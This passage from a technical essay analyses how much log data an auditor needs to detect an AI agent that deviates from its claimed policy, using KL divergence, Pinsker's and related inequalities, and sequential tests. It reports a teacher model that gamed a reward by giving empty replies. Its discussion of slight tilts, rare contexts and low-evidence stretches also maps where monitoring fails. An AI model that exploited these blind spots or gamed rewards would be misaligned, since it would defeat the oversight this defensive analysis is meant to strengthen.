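| Extra action: claimed at one in a million, taken once in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 33,500 | 66,800 |
| Missing action: claimed at one in 1,000, never taken | 0.0010 | 12,100 | 13,800 |
| Rare context: 5 nats in one context per 100,000 | 0.00005 | 242,000 | 532,000 |
| Slight tilt: a 50% choice becomes 51% | 0.0002 | 60,500 | 91,000 |

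For the extra action, we can merge all other actions into one, which gives

D = 0.0001·ln(0.0001/0.000001) + 0.9999·ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00046 − 0.00010 = 0.00036

Each time the agent takes the action, the log gains 4.6 nats of evidence against it, and each ordinary action takes away 0.0001 nats. Three occurrences provide 13.8 nats, enough for a false accusation rate of one in a million, but the ordinary actions between them reduce that total, so the auditor has to wait for a fourth. A deviating agent takes the action an average of 3.35 times in 33,500 steps, which is too few. After 66,800 steps, it has a 90% chance of having taken the action at least four times, while a compliant agent's chance is slightly below one in a million.

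In the previous section's example of a missing action, the agent stops passing requests to a human buyer, and the auditor accuses it if the action hasn't appeared in 13,800 steps. This test catches every agent that never takes the action, even though the auditor is allowed to miss 10% of them. Accusing a random nine in ten of the agents with such a log would use that allowance, but it would shorten the log by only about 100 steps.

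Suppose that in the rare context, the deviating agent always takes an action that its claimed policy takes with probability e^−5, or about 1 in 150. Three visits to this context provide 15 nats of evidence. A log of 242,000 actions contains 2.4 visits on average, and 56% of such logs contain fewer than three. The log must reach 532,000 actions to give a 90% chance of at least three visits. If the context comes up three times in the first thousand actions, the auditor can accuse the agent then.

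With the slight tilt, every order contributes evidence, but almost all of it is noise. After 1,000 orders, supplier A has received on average 10 more orders than an even split would give it, with a standard deviation of 16. After 91,000 orders, the average surplus is 910 and the standard deviation is 151, so the average is about six standard deviations above zero. Slight deviations require this much separation at these error rates.

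### What happens when a deviation gets smaller

If the rare context comes up half as often, the minimum doubles to 484,000 actions. If the tilt halves, so that A receives 50.5% of the orders, the minimum quadruples to 242,000, because the divergence of a nearly fair coin from a fair one is roughly proportional to the square of its bias.

The extra action lies between these cases. If the agent takes it once in 20,000 steps instead of once in 10,000, the minimum rises from 33,500 to 82,600, a factor of about 2.5. The action occurs half as often, and each occurrence provides less evidence, 3.9 nats instead of 4.6. The factor approaches 2 for actions that the claimed policy makes much less likely. If the claimed probability were 10^−30, it would be 2.02.

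We can see the transition by keeping the claimed probability fixed and reducing the actual one. For a rare action with claimed probability p that the agent takes r times as often as claimed,

D ≈ p·(r·ln r − r + 1)

The table applies this to an action claimed at one in a million.

| Actual rate per million | Excess over the claim, per million | Minimum log length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 33,500 |
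| 10 | 9 | 863,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 31 million |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 billion |

In the last step, the excess falls tenfold and the minimum rises eightyfold. When r is close to 1, the expression in brackets is about (r − 1)²/2, so a tenfold smaller excess requires a log a hundred times as long. A deviation in a very rare action can therefore still behave like a slight tilt, because what matters is how large the change in the action's probability is relative to the claimed probability.

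### Why omissions leave less evidence than additions

The same formula covers omissions. If an agent never takes the action, r = 0, and since r·ln r approaches zero as r does, the divergence is about p. This is the most evidence per action that an omission can provide. Taking the action more often than claimed has no such limit, because r·ln r − r keeps growing with r. If the claimed rate is one in 1,000, taking the action ten times as often produces 0.014 nats per action, fourteen times as much as never taking it. Never taking it provides about as much evidence as taking it 2.7 times as often as claimed.

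An agent that adds an action leaves events in its log that the claimed policy rarely produces, and each can provide many nats of evidence. Omitting an action leaves no such event and only makes each remaining action slightly more probable than claimed, by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the claimed probability of the omitted action. The evidence is then spread in tiny amounts over thousands of actions.

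Partial omissions are much harder to detect than complete ones. An agent that takes the action once in 2,000 steps instead of once in 1,000 diverges from its claimed policy by only 0.00015 nats per action. Detecting this takes at least about 79,000 actions, more than six times the minimum for an agent that drops the action completely.

An omission leaves far more evidence if the log shows when the action was due. Suppose one request in 1,000 exceeds a spending limit, and the claimed policy sends 99% of these requests to a human buyer. A deviating agent places all of these orders itself, which the claimed policy would do only 1% of the time, so each order provides 4.6 nats of evidence. That averages 0.0046 nats per action and lowers the minimum log length from 12,100 actions to about 2,600. Three such orders are enough for a false accusation rate of one in a million, and a log of 5,300 actions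 has a 90% chance of containing three. If the claimed policy sends every request above the limit to a human, a single such order proves the deviation.

The missing action in the first table had the same overall frequency, but it was equally likely at every step, whatever the context. An auditor who records how often requests reach a human, but not the amounts, cannot tell the two situations apart.

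### Deviations that nothing in the log marks

Suppose a reseller secretly sends 2% of the purchasing agent's decisions, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. Nothing in the log shows which ones. If ε is the fraction affected and G is the policy of the cheaper model, the actual policy is the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)·P + ε·G

For each action, let x = G(action)/P(action). The likelihood ratio between Q and P is then 1 + ε·(x − 1). If ε·x is small for every action, we can expand the logarithm. The terms proportional to ε cancel, because the average of x − 1 under P is zero, and the largest remaining term gives

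D(Q‖P) ≈ ½·ε²·χ²(G‖P), where χ²(G‖P) = Σ_a P(a)·(x − 1)²

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes prove that this holds for any pair of distributions with a finite χ², as ε goes to zero. An unmarked deviation that is half as frequent therefore needs a log four times as long.

Suppose the claimed policy splits orders evenly between A and B, but a cheaper model makes 2% of the decisions and always chooses A. The share of orders going to A rises from 50% to 51%. Here χ² is 1 and ε is 0.02, so the divergence is 0.0002 nats per action and the minimum is 60,500 actions. Now suppose the log also marks which model made each decision. Each decision by the cheaper model then provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which averages 0.0139 nats per action and lowers the minimum to about 870. A simple test would need about 1,300 actions, enough to give a 90% chance of seeing at least 20 decisions by the cheaper model, all for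 A. The agent behaves identically in both cases, but the mark lets the auditor ignore the 98% of decisions that follow the claimed policy, which would otherwise add random variation to the comparison.

The quadratic rule fails for actions that the claimed policy almost never takes. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, find where it stops holding, using the Hellinger distance to measure how far the mixture lies from the claimed policy. An action with x below 1/ε contributes roughly P(a)·(ε·x)², which scales with ε². An action with x above 1/ε contributes roughly ε·G(a), which scales with ε. At x = 1/ε, the affected decisions add about as many occurrences of the action as the claimed policy produces. Above that point, most occurrences come from the deviation, so each is incriminating by itself. The auditor can only notice a slight excess of occurrences when x is below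 1/ε, because most of them come from the claimed policy.

In Cai and Wu's best-known special case, the number of odd actions needed for detection depends on the strength of each one. The auditor gives every action a score. Under the claimed policy, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and odd actions score higher on average. The following figures apply their formula to a log of a million actions. They are only orders of magnitude, because the formula describes growth rates in very long logs.

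| Average shift in the score of an odd action | Odd actions needed in a million |
|---|---|
| 1.7 standard deviations | about 250 |
| 2.6 | about 30 |
| 3.7 | about 3 |
| 5.3 | about 1 |

For very weak shifts, the number needed approaches the square root of a million, or 1,000. Strong shifts need only a handful, because even the highest of a million compliant scores is unlikely to exceed 5. Cai and Wu also treat deviations that include actions the claimed policy never takes. If the expected number of these actions keeps growing with the log's length, the auditor can look for one. If it stays bounded, whether reliable detection is possible depends on the rest of the deviation.

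Watermarked text is one example. Some language model providers choose tokens with a secret key, so that anyone with the key can later test whether their model wrote a text. Editing breaks the link between the key and many of the tokens, so *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) treats an edited text as a mixture of watermarked and unwatermarked tokens. The paper proves that if the fraction of intact tokens shrinks faster than 1/√n as the text grows, the two error rates of any test add up to 1 in the limit, which is no better than guessing. If the fraction shrinks more slowly, detection also depends on how predictable the text is. When the intact fraction shrinks like n^−p and the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one shrinks like n^−q, reliable detection is possible if q + 2p is below 1 and impossible if it is above 1.

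Predictable text makes detection harder here because the key has little influence on a nearly certain token. An agent that departs from a nearly certain action, however, provides a lot of evidence. The square-root limit on the affected fraction still applies to unmarked deviations in which no single action provides strong evidence.

### What no test can do

So far the auditor has demanded strict error rates. We can also ask how short a log must be before every test is nearly useless. A test that accuses agents at random has α + β = 1, so 1 − α − β measures how much better a test is than guessing. Its largest possible value is the *total variation distance* between the distributions of logs under Q and P, which is the greatest difference in the probability that they give to any set of logs. *Pinsker's inequality* bounds this distance:

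1 − α − β ≤ √(D(log)/2)

The proof first divides logs into those a test flags and those it doesn't. As the previous section showed, merging outcomes can't raise the divergence, so the proof only needs to show that the divergence between two coins, with probabilities q and p of heads, is at least 2(q − p)². At q = p, the divergence and 2(q − p)² are both zero, and so are their slopes in q. The curvature of the divergence in q is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is at least 4, while the curvature of 2(q − p)² is exactly 4, so the divergence never falls below 2(q − p)². Setting q = 1 − β and p = α gives the inequality.

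If the divergence of the whole log is 0.02 nats, 1 − α − β can't exceed 0.1, so a test that falsely accuses 5% of compliant agents catches at most 15% of deviating ones. By the chain rule, the log's divergence is the sum of the divergences of its actions. If an agent that claims to choose A half the time instead chooses it with probability ½ + 0.1/√n in each of n actions, each action adds about 0.02/n nats, and the whole log has about 0.02 nats whatever its length. The agent would then choose A with probability 50.1% in a log of 10,000 orders, or 50.01% in a log of a million.

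The best test does slightly worse than the inequality allows. The tilt shifts the number of orders to A by a fifth of a standard deviation, so 1 − α − β is at most 0.08. With a 5% false accusation rate, the auditor catches about 7.4% of deviating agents. To meet the table's strict error rates of one false accusation in a million and one miss in ten, the auditor needs a tilt of at least about 3/√n, which is thirty times as large. In a log of a million orders, that means a tilt to 50.3% or more, while a tilt to less than 50.01% is practically undetectable.

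*Privacy Aware Learning* (2012) combines Pinsker's inequality with the chain rule in the same way for two coins that land heads with probabilities ½ + δ/2 and ½ − δ/2. For δ up to 1/3, no test on n tosses can have 1 − α − β above δ·√(3n/2). With δ = 0.01, the coins land heads 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, and the limit after 100 tosses is about 0.12.

The same limit applies to someone who can choose what to observe. Garivier and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that a gambler can't quickly identify the best of several similar slot machines. Suppose one machine pays out 51% of the time and another 50%. On average, a strategy that always gives the better machine at least an equal share of the pulls still spends at least a quarter of the first 625 or so on the worse one.

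Pinsker's inequality says nothing once the log's divergence reaches 2 nats, since the bound is then at least 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists replacements for this range, including the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and a simpler version of it by Alexandre Tsybakov:

α + β ≥ 1 − √(1 − exp(−D(log))) and α + β ≥ ½·exp(−D(log))

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is the stricter of the two limits once the divergence exceeds about 1.594 nats. At 3 nats, it implies that the false accusation and miss rates add up to at least 2.5%. Both inequalities constrain only the sum of these rates, so an auditor who tolerates few false accusations but more misses learns more from the 12.1-nat bound.

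Pinsker's inequality is also a poor guide for rare actions because it allows for the least favourable case, a nearly fair coin. Moving a probability from 50% to 50.1% gives a divergence of 0.000002 nats, as the inequality suggests, and a minimum of 6 million actions. The same absolute change from 0.1% to 0.2% gives 0.00039 nats and a minimum of 31,300 actions. A refined version of the inequality divides the squared difference by twice the larger probability, which gives 0.00025 nats for the rare action, much closer to the exact value. The textbook *Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses this refinement to show that bounds based directly on the KL divergence are much tighter for small probabilities than Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that follows from Pinsker's.

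Pinsker's inequality is also too generous when the deviation is blatant but seldom has an opportunity to occur. If the agent deviates only in a fraction f of contexts, a log without any of those contexts provides no evidence at all, so

1 − α − β ≤ 1 − (1 − f)^n ≤ n·f

A deviation confined to a rare context can stay invisible however strong the evidence is each time that context comes up. In 10,000 actions, a context that comes up once in 100,000 appears with a probability of about 9.5%, so no test can have 1 − α − β above 0.095. If each visit gives 5 nats of evidence, the log contains 0.5 nats on average, and Pinsker's inequality alone would only limit 1 − α − β to 0.5. The useful limit grows with √n for slight tilts and with n for blatant deviations in rare contexts, where n is the number of actions.

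### What a clean log rules out

Suppose an auditor checks a log of n actions against a list of forbidden ones and finds none. If the agent took a forbidden action with probability q at each step, the chance of such a log would be (1 − q)^n, or about exp(−n·q). This falls to 5% when n·q is about 3, because ln 20 is 2.996. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of forbidden actions is below 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. At this confidence level, a clean log of 30,000 actions rules out rates above 1 in 10,000. If the auditor accepts only a one-in-a-million chance of missing a higher rate, 3 becomes 13.8, and the same log rules out only rates above about 1 in 2,200.

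An agent that takes forbidden actions at a rate of 3/n or more would show at least one in at least 95% of logs of this length. The 95% is not the probability that the agent is safe. A clean log gives 3 nats of evidence for an agent that never takes forbidden actions over one that takes them at a rate of 3/n. An auditor who initially gave that deviation odds of 1 to 99 would lower them to about 1 to 2,000.

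For a deviation limited to one context, the n in the 3/n rule is the number of visits to that context. In a log of 300,000 actions, a context that comes up once in 100,000 appears about three times. Three visits are too few for the 3/n approximation, so the limit has to be calculated exactly. An agent that misbehaves on a share q of visits behaves correctly on all three with probability (1 − q)³, which is 5% when q is 63%. So 300,000 clean actions show only that the agent probably misbehaves in that context less than 63% of the time. If the context never appeared, the log gives no evidence about how the agent behaves there. It also gives no evidence about requests that arrive after the audit and differ from the logged ones.

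A clean log gives weaker evidence against slight tilts than against forbidden actions. Suppose all 30,000 actions were orders, split exactly evenly between A and B. At the same 95% level, this rules out only tilts larger than about 0.82/√n, or 0.47 percentage points. The log would be consistent with an agent that gives A 50.4% of its orders, about 120 more than an even split, but an agent expected to take five forbidden actions in a log of this length would almost certainly have been caught.

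## How much harm can an agent do before the log gives it away?

The KL divergence determines how soon an auditor can detect a deviation, but it doesn't measure the damage done in the meantime. An agent that commits a rare harmful act 100 times as often as it claims will do so three or four times before the auditor can prove the deviation, however long that takes. An agent that slightly favours one supplier will place hundreds or thousands of extra orders with it before the auditor can prove the bias, and the number grows as the bias shrinks. If a single act is catastrophic, the log may contain almost no evidence of the deviation until the damage is done.

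### Surprise and damage

The divergence depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on how much harm they do. Suppose the purchasing agent's claimed policy gives each of two actions a probability of one in a million. One adds a misspelt greeting to an order, and the other cancels every contract with supplier A. An agent that takes either action once in 10,000 steps diverges from the policy by 0.00036 nats per action, so the auditor needs an equally long log in both cases.

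A policy can also diverge widely and have a negligible effect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on training language models with imperfect rewards, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of tokens that a reward model (a model that scores replies) would rate highly. A chat model would produce the best string they found with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that replied with this string 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats per reply, yet its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points.

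Developers often use the KL divergence during training to keep a new policy close to an older one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions and ignores the situations those actions lead to. They instead compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. One test used a traffic simulator in which the training reward was average speed and the real aim was short commutes. In this and three other settings, a penalty on occupancy measures served the real aim better than a penalty on action probabilities.

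An auditor should look at the divergence of the whole log, because small divergences per action add up. At 0.0001 nats per action, 100,000 actions give a total of 10 nats, which is enough to make an outcome certain when its probability under the claimed policy is 1 in 22,000.

### Rare, blatant acts

Suppose the claimed policy commits a harmful act with a small probability p at each step, and the agent really commits it r times as often. Each act adds ln r nats of evidence. The ordinary actions between one act and the next take back 1 − 1/r nats on average, because they are slightly more likely under the claimed policy. An auditor who needs 12.1 nats, for one false accusation in a million and one missed agent in ten, therefore has to see on average at least

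12.1 / (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

acts. The claimed probability p has cancelled. As before, the auditor may decide from the log itself when to stop reading.

| Actual frequency as a multiple of the claimed one, r | Minimum average number of acts | Log length if the claim is one in a million | Log length if the claim is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 147 | 147,000 |
| 100 | 3.35 | 33,500 | 33.5 million |
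| 10 | 8.6 | 863,000 | 863 million |
| 2 | 63 | 31 million | 31 billion |
| 1.1 | 2,750 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 trillion |

If the act is a thousand times rarer and r is unchanged, the log must be a thousand times longer to expose the agent, but it contains no more acts. If each act is a false invoice for €5,000 and r is 100, the auditor should expect a loss of at least €16,750 by then, however long that takes.

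Real tests do somewhat worse than these minimums because acts come in whole numbers. Suppose the auditor checks the evidence after every action and accuses once it reaches 13.8 nats. As with a log of fixed length, this threshold keeps the false accusation rate at or below one in a million. With r at 100, the auditor needs at least four acts, as in the previous section. Four are enough about two-thirds of the time, and the average is 4.4. If the log goes on long enough, this auditor never misses a deviating agent.

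For r above about 500,000, the formula gives less than one act. The true minimum is an average of 0.9 acts per agent, because a log without the act favours the claimed policy, so an auditor can't catch nine agents in ten until nine in ten have acted. An auditor who relies on the act itself as evidence can at best prevent a second act.

The same reasoning applies to omissions. An agent that should pass some requests to a human buyer, but never does, will skip at least 12.1 of these handovers on average before the auditor can accuse it. If it skips only half of them, the minimum rises to about 39 skipped handovers. Again, the numbers don't depend on how rare the handovers are.

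### Slight tilts

Slight deviations do more damage before detection as they get smaller. If the claimed policy splits orders evenly and the agent gives supplier A a share of ½ + δ, the divergence is about 2δ² nats per order. The minimum log length is then 6.05/δ², and the number of excess orders in it is δ times as large:

excess orders ≈ 6.05/δ

If the agent tilts orders toward A by one percentage point, A receives at least 605 more orders than an even split would give it before the auditor can prove the deviation. With a tilt of 0.1 points, A receives at least 6,050 more. Because of random variation, these numbers are about 50% higher with the best fixed-length test, at 910 and 9,100.

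Suppose A charges €20 more per order than B. Cutting the agent's tilt toward A from 1 percentage point to 0.1 reduces the average loss per order from 20 cents to 2. But the auditor then needs a hundred times as many orders to detect the tilt, so the minimum loss before accusation rises from €12,100 to €121,000. The smaller tilt is therefore the greater concern for a company worried about total loss rather than the rate of loss, provided that the agent stays in use long enough.

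A log of n orders reliably reveals a tilt once the tilt reaches about 3/√n, or about 3√n excess orders. That is 300 excess orders in a log of 10,000 and 3,000 in a log of a million. The damage an agent can do before it is reliably detected therefore grows with the log, but more slowly than the log does.

Rare acts behave like tilts when r is close to 1. When r is 1.1, the agent commits at least 2,750 acts before accusation, but an agent following the claimed policy would have committed 2,500 of them anyway. The excess is 250, compared with about 31 when r is 2.

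### A single catastrophic act

Counting acts doesn't help if the first one is a disaster, such as an order that empties the company's account. The auditor needs to know how probable the deviation can make such an act while the log as a whole still looks normal.

Merging all possible logs into two groups, those with the event and those without, can't increase the divergence. If the event has probability p under the claimed policy and q under the actual one, then

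q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D(log)

Suppose the divergence of the whole log is 0.02 nats. At that level, every test does little better than guessing (see the previous section). If the claimed policy gives the catastrophe a probability of one in a million over the whole log, the inequality allows a true probability of up to 0.29%, about 2,900 times as high.

A stricter claim helps little. The limit falls only to 0.15% if the claimed probability is one in a billion, and to 0.10% if it is one in a trillion. The inequality depends on the logarithm of the claimed probability, so reducing that probability a thousandfold adds 6.9 nats to the evidence that the event would provide. Only a claimed probability of exactly zero rules out the event, because any chance of it happening would then make the divergence infinite.

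Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, write that a penalty on the KL divergence keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.29% is very unlikely in a single log. But a company that runs a thousand such agents should expect about three catastrophes, whereas under the claimed policy only about one in a thousand such fleets would have a catastrophe at all. Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse, because a limit of 0.1 allows a 10% chance of an event that the reference policy never causes.

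Even after a catastrophe, the log may not settle whether the agent deviated. The event provides about 8 nats of evidence, so an auditor who initially gave deviation a probability of 1 in 100,000 would still put the odds at about 35 to 1 against it and might conclude that the company had been unlucky. Pooling the logs of many identical agents helps, since 605 logs at 0.02 nats each provide 12.1 nats, but those logs contain about 1.7 catastrophes on average. The formula for rare acts also gives 1.7 for r = 2,900 when applied to whole logs instead of single actions.

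### A bound on the expected cost

Most deviations have more than one possible cost. Let c be the total cost of everything that a log records. An inequality named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan limits its average under the actual policy. For every λ > 0,

E_Q[c] ≤ (D(log) + ln E_P[exp(λc)]) / λ

The proof uses a third distribution R, which gives expensive logs more weight than P does: R(log) = P(log)·exp(λc)/Z, where Z = E_P[exp(λc)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence of Q from R can't be negative, and writing it out gives

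D(log) − λ·E_Q[c] + ln Z ≥ 0

Rearranging this gives the bound. The auditor needs only the claimed policy and a limit on the divergence, and can choose whichever λ makes the bound smallest.

If the total cost follows a normal distribution under P, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ gives

E_Q[c] ≤ μ + σ·√(2·D(log))

At 0.02 nats, the average cost can rise by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. At 12.1 nats, just enough for the auditor to reach a verdict, the limit is 4.9 standard deviations. Take the slight tilt of one percentage point, and count each order to A as a cost of 1. The total cost over 60,500 orders then has a standard deviation of 123, and 4.9 times that is the 605 excess orders from before.

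If the harm in a log is scored between 0 and some maximum C, the average harm can rise by at most C·√(D(log)/2). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives the same limit for a harm score between 0 and 1 by applying Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. The paper warns that the limit holds only under the conditions in which the divergence was measured. Its training penalty used a different condition from plain chat, so the small divergences recorded during training put no limit on how much the rate of unsafe replies in plain chat could change. Likewise, if test requests differ from real ones, an auditor who measures the divergence on test requests gets no limit on the harm the agent does on real ones.

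For bounded costs, the square-root bound is loose when the expensive event is rare. With a maximum loss of €10 million and a divergence of 0.02 nats, it allows the average cost to rise by €1 million. If the auditor also knows that the claimed policy causes the loss only once in a million logs, the full Donsker-Varadhan bound with the best λ limits the rise to €28,700, or 0.29% of the maximum loss.

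### When costs have heavy tails

The bound requires E_P[exp(λc)] to be finite for some λ above zero. *Heavy-tailed* costs don't meet this condition, because the probability of a cost above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues cite financial returns as an example.

No better proof could restore the bound for heavy-tailed costs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under a reference distribution, some other distribution has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference as small as one likes. They apply this to rewards in training, but it also holds for costs. To build such a distribution, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to k/t, where k is a constant. This adds at least about k to the average, since values above t now occur a fraction k/t of the time. The divergence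 is at most about (k/t)·ln(1/tail), where "tail" is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/tail) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose that under the claimed policy an order costs more than x thousand euros with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. The average cost is then €1,500. The table shows the effect of raising the probability of exceeding t thousand euros to 10/t. The last column gives a different divergence, the Rényi divergence of order 2.

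| Threshold t, thousands of euros | Claimed probability of exceeding it | Actual probability | KL divergence, nats per order | Average cost per order | Rényi divergence of order 2, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 1.06 | €16,400 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 0.020 | €16,500 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.00029 | €16,500 | 18.4 |

The average cost is eleven times the claimed one in every row, while the KL divergence falls by a factor of more than 3,000. This couldn't happen if costs had a light tail. For example, if they followed an exponential distribution, raising the average elevenfold would take a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

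The bound on the number of acts still holds. In the last row, the first order above the threshold provides about 30 nats of evidence and exposes the agent at once. But that order costs at least a billion euros, and the KL divergence doesn't limit how much more it could cost. The auditor can bound the number of blatant acts in advance, but bounding their cost requires a separate limit on the cost of each act.

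Companies don't have unlimited money, and a fixed spending limit on each order makes the cost bounded again. The limit has to apply to the actual losses, because recording every large loss as a moderate one would satisfy the mathematical condition without protecting anyone. Kwa and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

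Their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and the authors think training is more likely to produce other policies. They also found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. For instance, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chat model. The evidence from 30,000 strings of random tokens was ambiguous. These were scores of text, however, so they are weak evidence of how an agent's financial losses are distributed.

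Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence as a replacement for KL in training. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(Q‖P) = ln[Σ_a Q(a)^α·P(a)^(1−α)] / (α − 1)

It gives more weight than KL to outcomes that Q makes much more likely than P does, and it approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on it keeps the average reward finite for tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails but not power laws like the 1/x³ in the example. For those, the order-2 version still works if the cost has a finite variance, since the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

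E_Q[c] − E_P[c] ≤ √(χ²(Q‖P)·Var_P(c))

and the order-2 divergence is ln(1 + χ²). Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend χ², applied to occupancy measures.

These divergences are useful to a developer who can compute both policies and restrict one of them during training, but less useful to an auditor. In the last row of the table, the Rényi divergence comes almost entirely from orders that the agent places once in 100,000 times. A log of 10,000 orders would usually contain none of them, so an auditor couldn't use it to estimate the divergence.

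### A language model with a divergence budget

Cohen and colleagues tested how a language model behaves when its divergence is limited to a fixed amount. One copy of Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, played a teacher in a written conversation, and a second copy played the student. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation, or episode, lasted 256 tokens.

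The researchers trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward actions that earn more reward. They built a network whose total divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats per episode, instead of using the usual penalty per token. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

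The teacher learned to give empty replies, because the student often responded with silence too, and the scoring model rated silence as neutral, worth 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could establish this pattern almost immediately. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the episode. With 10 nats, it kept the conversation silent only part of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 88.7% of those with the 20-nat teacher. These percentages come from one automated judge and one artificial reward, so their exact values matter little, but the replies had plainly become worse.

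An auditor who knew both policies would need about one episode to detect either teacher, since 12.1 nats is 1.2 times the smaller budget and 0.6 times the larger. The teacher used most of its budget, and so left most of the evidence, in the first few empty replies. After several rounds of silence, the original Mixtral also predicted more silence, so each further empty reply used almost none of the budget. Most of the damage happened in the part of the log that contained the least evidence. An auditor who received only the second half of the transcript would see the teacher behave much as the claimed model would have in the same context.

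This also explains what happened when Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the total budget the same. The divergence per token halved, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

A more general proof covers idealised predictors, which average over all computable explanations of the data and give shorter explanations more weight. Such a predictor can't rule out simple behaviour in a situation without precedent, even if the people it learned from would never behave that way. If a predictor P gives some harmful policy Q a weight w, then P(log) is at least w·Q(log) for every log. The evidence that an agent follows Q rather than P can therefore never exceed ln(1/w) nats, however long the log gets. If w is 1 in 100,000, the limit is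 11.5 nats. Any test that catches nine in ten agents following Q will then falsely accuse at least 9 in a million compliant ones, so no log is long enough to catch that many while falsely accusing only one in a million.

In that case the problem is the claimed policy, which already allows for the harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues suspect a milder form of this in their experiment. A divergence of 10 nats would mean that about one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, which they find implausible. Silence was probably more likely under Mixtral than it is among human teachers. An agent can therefore diverge only slightly from a model that imitates people but much more from the people themselves, even infinitely if they would never do something the model occasionally does.

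Their proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation that remains plausible, and the probability left over is the chance that it asks a human for help. Nobody knows how to compute this efficiently for a large language model. A later theoretical paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the requirement that the agent stay close to a reference policy. Its agent assumes that losses far larger than any it has met are possible, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from untried plans and much to lose. When its expected reward falls below a fixed level, a trusted mentor takes over. The paper proves that if a short program can recognise a kind of event, the agent's own policy never triggers that kind of event before a mentor has. The guarantee does not cover harmful acts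 that only a long program can recognise, or anything that the mentors themselves would do.

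## What does the auditor lose by not knowing when or how the agent will deviate?

An auditor who doesn't know when an agent will start to deviate, or in what way, needs a longer log than one who does. If the auditor can list the possibilities in advance, the extra evidence needed grows with the logarithm of their number. A list of 1,000 suspected policies adds 6.9 nats, about half of what a one-in-a-million false accusation rate already requires. Testing for any difference at all, without a list, takes far more data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can take more than 70 times as much as testing for a known deviation.

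### Looking at the log more than once

An ordinary test has a false accusation rate of 5% only if the auditor applies it once, to a log whose length doesn't depend on its contents. A company's log grows every day, and the auditor wants to check it every day. Suppose the purchasing agent splits its orders evenly, and the auditor tests for an uneven split at the 5% level. Five equally spaced checks give a 14% chance of at least one false accusation, ten give 19% and a hundred give 37%. If the checks never end, the auditor eventually accuses every compliant agent, because the surplus of orders to one supplier, measured in standard deviations, sooner or later passes any fixed limit.

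*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this mistake back to William Feller, who noticed it in research on extra-sensory perception in 1940. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. An auditor could divide α among the planned checks, but this would make each check stricter than necessary, because successive checks share most of their data.

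Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a better solution, the sequential probability ratio test. The auditor adds up the evidence after every action and stops when the total reaches or passes one of two limits. The auditor accuses the agent at the upper limit, ln((1 − β)/α), and clears it at the lower limit, ln(β/(1 − α)). If the false accusation rate α is one in a million and the miss rate β is one in ten, the limits are 13.7 and −2.3 nats.

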